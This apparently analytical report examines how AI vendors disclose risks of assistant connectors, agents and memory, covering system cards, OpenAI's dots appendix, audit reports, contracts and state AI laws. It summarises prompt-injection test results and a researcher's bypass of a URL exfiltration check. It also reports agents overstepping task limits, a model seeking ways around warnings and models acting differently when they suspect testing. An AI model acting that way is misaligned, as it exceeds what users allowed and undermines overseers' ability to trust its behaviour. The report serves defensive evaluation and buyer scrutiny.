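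The cards also briefly cover misuse by employees. OpenAI tested how models respond to harmful requests in chats with connected plugins, and found that Astra was better than Sol at recognizing the harm. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in longer conversations about tracking and surveillance. That warning is relevant to the manager who wants weekly reports on the new hire, and is more specific than any in the connector guides.

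### The dots appendix

OpenAI launched dots on September 29. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, uses connected tools, and follows up on recurring work through email, Slack and text messages. In an appendix added to the Astra card the same day, OpenAI explains that proactive work exposes dots to more email and other content from connected apps, and reports new tests for that risk.

In the largest test, OpenAI sent each dot 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks that tried to make it reveal private information, forward mail or redirect a payment. The senders looked realistic, and the attacker knew the dot's confirmation policy and tools. No attack succeeded in 100 runs, which is impressive. But the sample is better counted as 100 runs than as 16,600 hostile emails, because all the emails in a run went to the same agent. If 3% of such runs ended in a successful attack, a test of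 100 runs would still have about a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks.

Human testers had more success. They impersonated coworkers and online services and found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and reports that this mitigated the problems in the scenarios it tested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers took part or how often they succeeded.

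OpenAI also gives a reason for releasing dots despite the remaining risk. It says it is still addressing known vulnerabilities, but that attacks were often hard to reproduce and usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. An internal advisory group reviewed a longer report. The 2025 ChatGPT agent card did not make this kind of argument about prompt injection.

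The least reassuring result came from a test without attackers, in which OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without notice. Dots overstepped moderately in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. Typical cases included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. None was severe. But a dot is meant to work for weeks, and since the rate more than doubled with five extra tasks, it is unclear how high it would be after fifty.

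A longer time limit alone didn't have this effect. When OpenAI repeated the test with warnings, Astra looked for a way around them in 15% to 17% of runs, whether it had four simulated minutes or a simulated year. OpenAI cautions that Astra did less with the longest limit, which may have lowered the rate in those runs.

OpenAI also measured how well auto-review, its automated reviewer, works for dots. It altered employees' tasks to make an action unacceptable, with 30 examples in each of six categories, and counted how many the reviewer rejected. It then ran 5,000 real employee requests through the reviewer to see how many it would have blocked. The reviewer was slightly weaker when it wasn't clear what the user had authorized. The second test is important because a reviewer that blocks everything would get a perfect score on the first.

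None of the dots tests involves planting a false memory in one conversation and checking whether it affects a later one. The series of tasks comes closest, since information from one task could carry over into the next, but nobody was trying to plant anything. The appendix does provide far more evidence about ongoing work without supervision than the documents for workspace agents or Claude Cowork do.

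### Why a model's result may not carry over

The clearest evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several versions old. According to VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When it worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A customer who relied on the coding result alone would have underestimated the risk of using the graphical interface.

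A model's test results can also make a product look worse than it is. Attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time before Anthropic added its safeguards and 0.5% afterwards, according to VentureBeat. With the safeguards on and extended thinking off, none succeeded. Most administrators would reject a browser agent with the first rate, but that rate comes from a version Anthropic doesn't sell.

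In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company that uses the model through another product without those instructions can't assume the same improvement.

It isn't always clear which model's system card applies. When Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers it with Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after fifteen tries was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

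Newer models aren't necessarily safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, eleven weeks after Astra's. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its overview, which acknowledges regressions in jailbreak resistance that led OpenAI to adjust when the models refuse. These regressions don't prove that GPT-6.2 is easier to attack by email, because such an attack is a prompt injection from someone else, not a jailbreak by the user. But they are a good reason not to assume that earlier results still apply.

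Models may also behave differently when they treat a prompt as a likely test. The outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says that makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. This problem would affect a feature report as much as a model card. Replaying real work, as OpenAI did for part of its auto-review test, might reduce the problem.

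OpenAI itself doesn't rely fully on inheritance. The summary of its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, separates safeguards in the model from those in the product, such as limits on network access. When OpenAI put Astra into dots, it repeated tests it had already run on Astra. It also confirmed that its cybersecurity filters blocked about as much as they did in Codex, which was worth checking. The email attacks and the long series of tasks were new tests that the model's card alone would not have included.

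The inheritance argument is therefore reasonable for a small addition, such as a connector that only reads a calendar and uses the same model and safeguards as a product the vendor has already tested. It is much weaker for a feature that sends email, starts work on its own or remembers what it reads, because these abilities change how many tries an attacker gets and what a successful attack can do.

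### Microsoft's application cards

In September 2024, Microsoft published a "transparency note" for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a type of document that sits between an admin guide and a risk report. In *Now available*, a post on Microsoft's blog, Summers (2024) called the note a "simple, central document" that explains how Copilot combines language models with Microsoft's office apps, and described it as a step toward ISO 42001 certification.

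On February 17, 2026, Microsoft retired the note and moved its contents into an "application card". Microsoft also has a separate card for Copilot Cowork, which is its own product despite the name's similarity to Anthropic's. That *Application card* stresses considering the whole application, including its users and the environment around it. This suits buyers better than a focus on the model, because companies buy applications.

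The cards cover intended uses, capabilities, limitations, and the choices that affect how an application performs, according to Microsoft. An individual card may go further, but that list leaves out test results. The dots appendix does much better on the six questions:

| Question | OpenAI's dots appendix | Microsoft's application cards, by their stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| What can the system newly do? | Answered | Intended uses and capabilities |
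| Who could come to harm, and how? | Mostly answered, but not for planted memories | Limitations, which could include some harms |
| What did the vendor test, and who did it? | Answered, with few details about the human testers | Not listed |
| What were the results? | Figures for automated tests, none for human testers | Not listed |
| How much does each safeguard help? | Measured for auto-review; claimed for the revised confirmation policy | Choices that affect behavior, with no promise to measure them |
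| What risk remains, and why release? | Answered briefly | Not listed |

Microsoft still publishes transparency notes for consumers. Microsoft (2026) says its note for individual Copilot users, updated in November, will help readers understand "the choices we made". The card for business customers refers instead to the choices that application owners can make. The difference in wording is small, but it matches the way connector guides leave much of the work to administrators, who need to know what Microsoft decided before they saw any settings, and why, as well as which settings affect Copilot's behavior.

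### Other companies' agents

OpenAI and Anthropic may publish more than most vendors. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of AI agents in use, built from public information and correspondence with developers. It found plenty of information about what the agents could do and where companies used them, but little about safety and risk management.

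A second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), followed a year later. It covers 30 widely used agents and records details in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. Separate categories for evaluation and safety are useful because they let readers count a security certificate as one kind of evidence without treating it as a test of the agent's behavior.

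The sample covers popular products, chosen because they are likely to have the largest effect, so the results may not hold for small vendors, which have fewer people to write such documents. It also came out in February 2026, before OpenAI launched workspace agents, ChatGPT Work and dots, so it can't show whether the dots appendix was the start of a better practice or an exception.

### From the trust center to the card

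A buyer who wanted to combine the two sets of documents would have to find the second set herself. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's Trust Portal highlighted one safety publication, "Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models", which is about using one model to monitor another's reasoning for signs of cheating. That publication won't help a buyer decide whether to connect a mailbox. The portal's text didn't mention system cards, and the *App Security Whitepaper* doesn't link to one. OpenAI's page of system cards didn't mention the portal on November 24.

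Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 links to the company's trust center. That helps someone who already has the card, but a buyer is more likely to start at the trust center.

To find the results for dots, a buyer has to know that it uses GPT-6 Astra, because they are in that model's card. The card's first edition gave prompt injection about two pages out of more than 70. Summaries can also mislead. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5 highlighted the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined the whole card and concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. These findings can both be true if they come from different tests, but the analysis criticized Anthropic for reporting the bad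 news quietly under a reassuring headline.

Suppose the administrator finds the Astra card anyway and applies its 0.21% to the 2,000 hostile messages a month in the earlier example. She would expect about four successful attacks a month, before subtracting any that domain rules or approval requests would stop. That estimate could be much too high, because most hostile email is cruder than anything GPT-Red writes and ChatGPT may have other safeguards that catch it. It could also be too low, because a determined attacker can keep trying, and Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios after fifteen tries. To choose between the two rates, she would need a test of the mail connector with her own settings.

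## Who can read these documents, check them and hold a vendor to them?

Anyone can read most of what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about connectors and memory, but OpenAI keeps its SOC 2 report behind a login. Customers can enforce a signed contract more easily than a statement in a whitepaper. California's and New York's laws on the most powerful AI models don't clearly require a new report when a company adds a connector or a memory feature. The EU's voluntary code might require one in some cases.

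### Public, login required and confidential

| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| System cards, usage policies and most help pages | Anyone |
| OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate | Anyone, through the Trust Portal |
| OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* | Anyone with the web address, although its pages carry the label "Confidential & proprietary" |
| Full specification of OpenAI's connector logs | Owners and administrators logged in to their workspace |
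| OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report | Customers with a Trust Portal account |
| Anthropic's compliance documents | People who request copies through its Trust Portal |

The label on the whitepaper is odd, since OpenAI hosts the file at a public address. It may be left over from a time when sales staff sent the document to customers, but a journalist might still hesitate to quote a document with that label.

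The SOC 2 report has stricter confidentiality terms. Salesforce's compliance site has a copy of OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025, and its *SOC 2 Report* page lists OpenAI's terms for reading it. Anyone who opens the report accepts those terms on behalf of their employer. They may use it only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their own company and its affiliates, and may show it only to colleagues who need it for that purpose. Sharing it with anyone else requires OpenAI's written consent, unless the law compels disclosure. The terms on OpenAI's own portal may differ.

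Under these terms, an administrator who found nothing about prompt injection in the system description could decide against the mail connector, but she probably couldn't warn administrators at other companies. A journalist could open the report only if her employer were considering OpenAI's services, and she couldn't publish what she found. An independent researcher with no such employer couldn't use it at all.

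An organization can choose to publish its audit report, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done on its website. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) includes the auditor's report, management's statement and a description of the system the auditor examined. OpenAI runs a much larger operation and would reveal more by publishing its Type 2 report. But it could release the list of features the auditor examined without the details of its network.

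Researchers can also test the products directly. OpenAI runs a bug bounty program, which pays people who report security flaws, and promises not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. Outside researchers found most of the connector and agent flaws that became public in 2025 and 2026, and none of them needed an audit report to do so. Admin controls are harder for them to test. OpenAI offers parameter constraints to Enterprise administrators, so a researcher with a personal subscription can attack the mail connector but can't check whether the domain rule would have stopped the attack.

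### The same features on a personal account

An individual subscriber can read the business pages, but many of the promises there don't apply to her. OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train its models on data from ChatGPT Enterprise, Business, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers, or from its API. The list doesn't include personal plans, so someone who connects Gmail to a personal account has to check her own data settings, even though the connector may look identical to the one at work.

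OpenAI's SOC 2 report also covers business products. Anthropic's certifications page is likewise about commercial products such as Claude for Work. It sends users of Free, Pro and Max accounts to a separate article, including those who use Claude Code through such an account. Personal users can't cite the attestation as evidence, though they presumably benefit from some of the same security work, because the vendors are unlikely to run entirely separate systems for them.

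A personal user also lacks the protections that need an administrator. She has no compliance logs to search after an attack, and nobody else can restrict her assistant to certain recipients. She does get the model's training to resist planted instructions. The system card is more useful to her than the trust center because it contains test results for the model she uses.

This matters to companies too, since an employee can have both kinds of account. If she connects her work mailbox to her personal ChatGPT account, company mail goes where the company's logs, approval settings and contract don't apply. OpenAI has a control that blocks personal accounts from connecting to an app with a company email address.

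The control is weaker than the whitepaper's table of examples suggests, where OpenAI shows the connection failing. By November, according to OpenAI's help article on admin controls, an Enterprise customer had to ask OpenAI Support to turn the restriction on and name the apps it should cover. Verifying the company's domain isn't enough. The restriction also leaves existing connections in place, so an employee who had already connected her mailbox would keep her access. To remove that access, an administrator has to find the existing connections and revoke them in the mail service itself.

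### What the revision histories record

OpenAI's whitepaper ends with a revision history, which OpenAI describes as a "transparent record of all material updates". It has 22 entries across three updates:

- **November 19, 2025:** OpenAI replaced the diagrams with sharper ones and clarified how administrators enable certain connectors.
- **December 15, 2025:** It renamed connectors "apps", added a section on widgets, and stated more clearly that custom connectors are third-party services.
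- **June 2026:** It added plugins, parameter constraints, controls for write actions and a setup checklist, among other things, and removed products it had discontinued.

None of the entries mentions a test of the model, an attack success rate or a change in how well the safeguards work. Most concern new controls and new names. Such a history can still be useful. In a June entry, OpenAI noted that GitHub now follows the rule against connecting company accounts to unapproved workspaces, which it didn't when the first edition came out. A company that had relied on the rule could learn from this to check its old GitHub connections.

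The whitepaper's first edition is undated, but it must have come out before the November 19 update. *ChatGPT Enterprise Connectors*, from the data-security company Varonis, dates the beta release of connectors to June 2025. The first edition probably came out after August 6, because the whitepaper mentions the AgentFlayer attack and none of the updates records adding it. The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has that date. It describes an attack through Google Drive that appears to be AgentFlayer.

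If so, customers waited between five weeks and five and a half months for the whitepaper. This estimate is right only if OpenAI recorded every material change. In OpenAI's favor, connectors were still in beta then. They became generally available in December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, so the whitepaper was ready by the full launch.

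The same article says OpenAI patched ZombieAgent on December 16, one day after the whitepaper's second update. The next edition, six months later, didn't mention it. OpenAI may not consider a whitepaper the right place for a list of fixed flaws, and many software companies publish such lists separately. But a sentence on what OpenAI had changed would have helped customers.

Help pages keep up with the product better but keep less of a record of their changes. OpenAI's article on admin controls shows only "Updated: 25 days ago", with no list of changes. An administrator who saved a copy would later have trouble telling which day it was from. If OpenAI narrowed a promise, as it did in October with its statement about logging, she would notice only by comparing the new page with an old copy.

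The connectors change much faster than any of these documents. PromptArmor's *Claude and GPT connectors change every 9 minutes* logs changes to connectors' tools and permissions. In June, one connector for Claude added 122 tools, and another that could only read gained permission to write. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, and its headline number includes many connectors that a given company would never use. The change from reading to writing still matters, because a company that approved a read-only connector might assume it could not change anything.

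PromptArmor also reports that ChatGPT added a field where a connector's developer can write instructions that go directly to the model. Developers can use it to explain how their tools work, but an attacker could also put text there, so a risk report on connectors would have to cover it.

### Contracts and deception law

A vendor's public statement becomes a contract term only if the customer's agreement includes or refers to it. OpenAI offers business customers a data processing addendum, a contract about how it handles personal data. It also offers ChatGPT for Healthcare and API healthcare customers a business associate agreement, which US health-privacy law requires before a supplier handles patient records. The whitepaper describes the product, and business contracts often specify that the signed documents are the whole agreement. A customer who needs the assistant to ask before every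 write action should therefore try to get that into the contract. A hospital group might succeed, but a ten-person firm that signed up online probably has no one to negotiate with.

A contract can also cover less than the whole product. In June, OpenAI said in the whitepaper that its business associate agreement did not yet cover connectors. A hospital could have signed the agreement for ChatGPT and still lacked its protection for patient records that passed through a connector.

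Deception law covers statements outside the contract. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the customer's decision. In 2020, for example, the FTC settled with the video-call company Zoom. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption but, according to the FTC, kept keys that could have let it access customers' meetings.

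Zoom's claim was specific enough to prove wrong, and OpenAI's promise of confirmation before write actions is specific enough to test. OpenAI's claim of increased resistance to prompt injection would be much harder to challenge, because even a small improvement would make it true. OpenAI tells customers that its safeguards don't eliminate the risk, so a customer who suffered an attack would struggle to argue that the company had promised to eliminate it.

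This gives vendors a reason to stay vague. A company that publishes an attack success rate of 2% may have to defend the figure if customers see 10%. It would have much less to defend if it published no figure. OpenAI and Anthropic still publish rates in their system cards, along with descriptions of the tests that make it clear a rate applies to those attacks and not to every customer's mailbox.

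States can also enforce their own deception laws. New York expanded its attorney general's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices this year, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026).

### Whether a new feature triggers a report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest AI models to publish "transparency reports". The table also includes the EU's code for general-purpose AI models and a newer California law on companion chatbots.

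| Rule | What triggers a report or assessment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same words | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A new model, or a change that seriously weakens the case that its risks are acceptable | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
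| California SB 1119 | A "new or substantially modified companion chatbot" | Signed September 10, 2026 |

A connector or memory feature probably doesn't trigger a report under SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Connecting an existing model to a mailbox involves no further training, and releasing it inside a new product doesn't obviously make it a new model.

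California's law defines the frontier models it regulates by how much computing power went into their training, so it is a stretch to argue that new assistant features count as a change to the model. The argument relies on the law's broad definition of an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system with some level of autonomy. An assistant that can suddenly send email and work overnight has changed a lot as a system.

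The answer also depends partly on the companies. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a new report. OpenAI or Anthropic could write in its framework that adding write actions or long-term memory counts as such a modification. Customers can look up the company's rule, and the company is legally required to follow its framework.

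Even a report triggered this way might omit the mail connector. Large developers have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with biological or similar weapons, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight. The leak of one employee's home address wouldn't qualify, though an agent that broke into other companies' systems overnight might. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but that ban wouldn't cover an exaggerated claim about ordinary prompt injection.

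New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantially revised version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its trigger for a transparency report, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, is the same as California's. Developers must also explain when they consider a model modified enough to need a report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Companies that only build products on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A startup could therefore sell an assistant with memory and a dozen connectors without having to publish a report.

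New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules and might clarify whether new tools count as a modification. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years and after certain changes, according to New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The penalty for not filing, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). That comes to $365,000 a year, a trivial amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the list won't include information about their connectors.

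Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU's code is closer to what a buyer of connectors would want. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025 to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have good reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. The code's examples include giving the model more tools and changing how it fits into other systems, so a connector could count. But a change requires an update only if it affects large-scale risks, such as those from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A connector that reads calendars almost certainly wouldn't meet that test, while an agent with write access across thousands of companies might. The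 full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

Lawmakers can regulate a product instead of a model, as California did with SB 1119. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children can use, a company must assess the risks to them and document how it will reduce those risks. It must also turn off long-term memory by default for child users, with some exceptions from age 16, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The law exempts certain workplace chatbots, so it won't help the administrator. But a similar rule for business assistants would avoid the question of whether a connector modifies the model, because the rule would apply to changes in the product.

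California may go further. On November 18, the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Laws signed in September will also require AI auditors to register with the state and bar them from reviewing their own earlier work. Companies don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit may reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The rules apply to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they probably don't cover an ordinary SOC 2 examination, which companies undergo to reassure customers.

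### What secrecy protects

Vendors have a good reason to keep some of this material private, since attackers could use it. A SOC 2 report can describe which systems a company monitors and which it leaves to suppliers. A successful prompt injection can work on thousands of customers until the vendor fixes the flaw, and a detailed account of a filter could help attackers write messages that avoid it.

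Even when secrecy works, it keeps customers from knowing what a safeguard does. In December 2023, OpenAI added a check to stop ChatGPT from leaking data through web addresses, but it was unclear how the check decided which addresses were safe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how its author, a security researcher, worked out parts of the check by experiment, found ways around it, and discovered that OpenAI hadn't applied it in some places, including the Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI made further changes around August 2025 and later published a paper on its approach.

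Keeping the check's rules private may have slowed less skilled attackers, but it didn't stop a determined one. It also meant that a company whose staff used the Mac app had no way of knowing that those staff lacked the protection. OpenAI could have disclosed which apps had the check without explaining how it judged an address.

Sometimes the information is public but in a place where buyers are unlikely to look. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI's launch post for Atlas said too little about prompt injection. The most detailed explanation he had seen was a long Twitter post by OpenAI's head of security the day after the launch. Since OpenAI had already explained the risk publicly, it had no security reason to leave it out of its Atlas guide for business customers.

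Attack success rates and test designs are much safer to publish than the attacks themselves. OpenAI published both for dots without giving readers a working attack to copy. Knowing that a product resists most attacks may discourage some attackers. A high success rate could attract them, which is a reason to give the vendor a few weeks to fix the problem before publishing, as security researchers commonly do with flaws they find.

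SB 53 lets developers remove material from their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, among other reasons. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible rule, and a vendor could follow it when withholding the text of attacks from a report on a connector.
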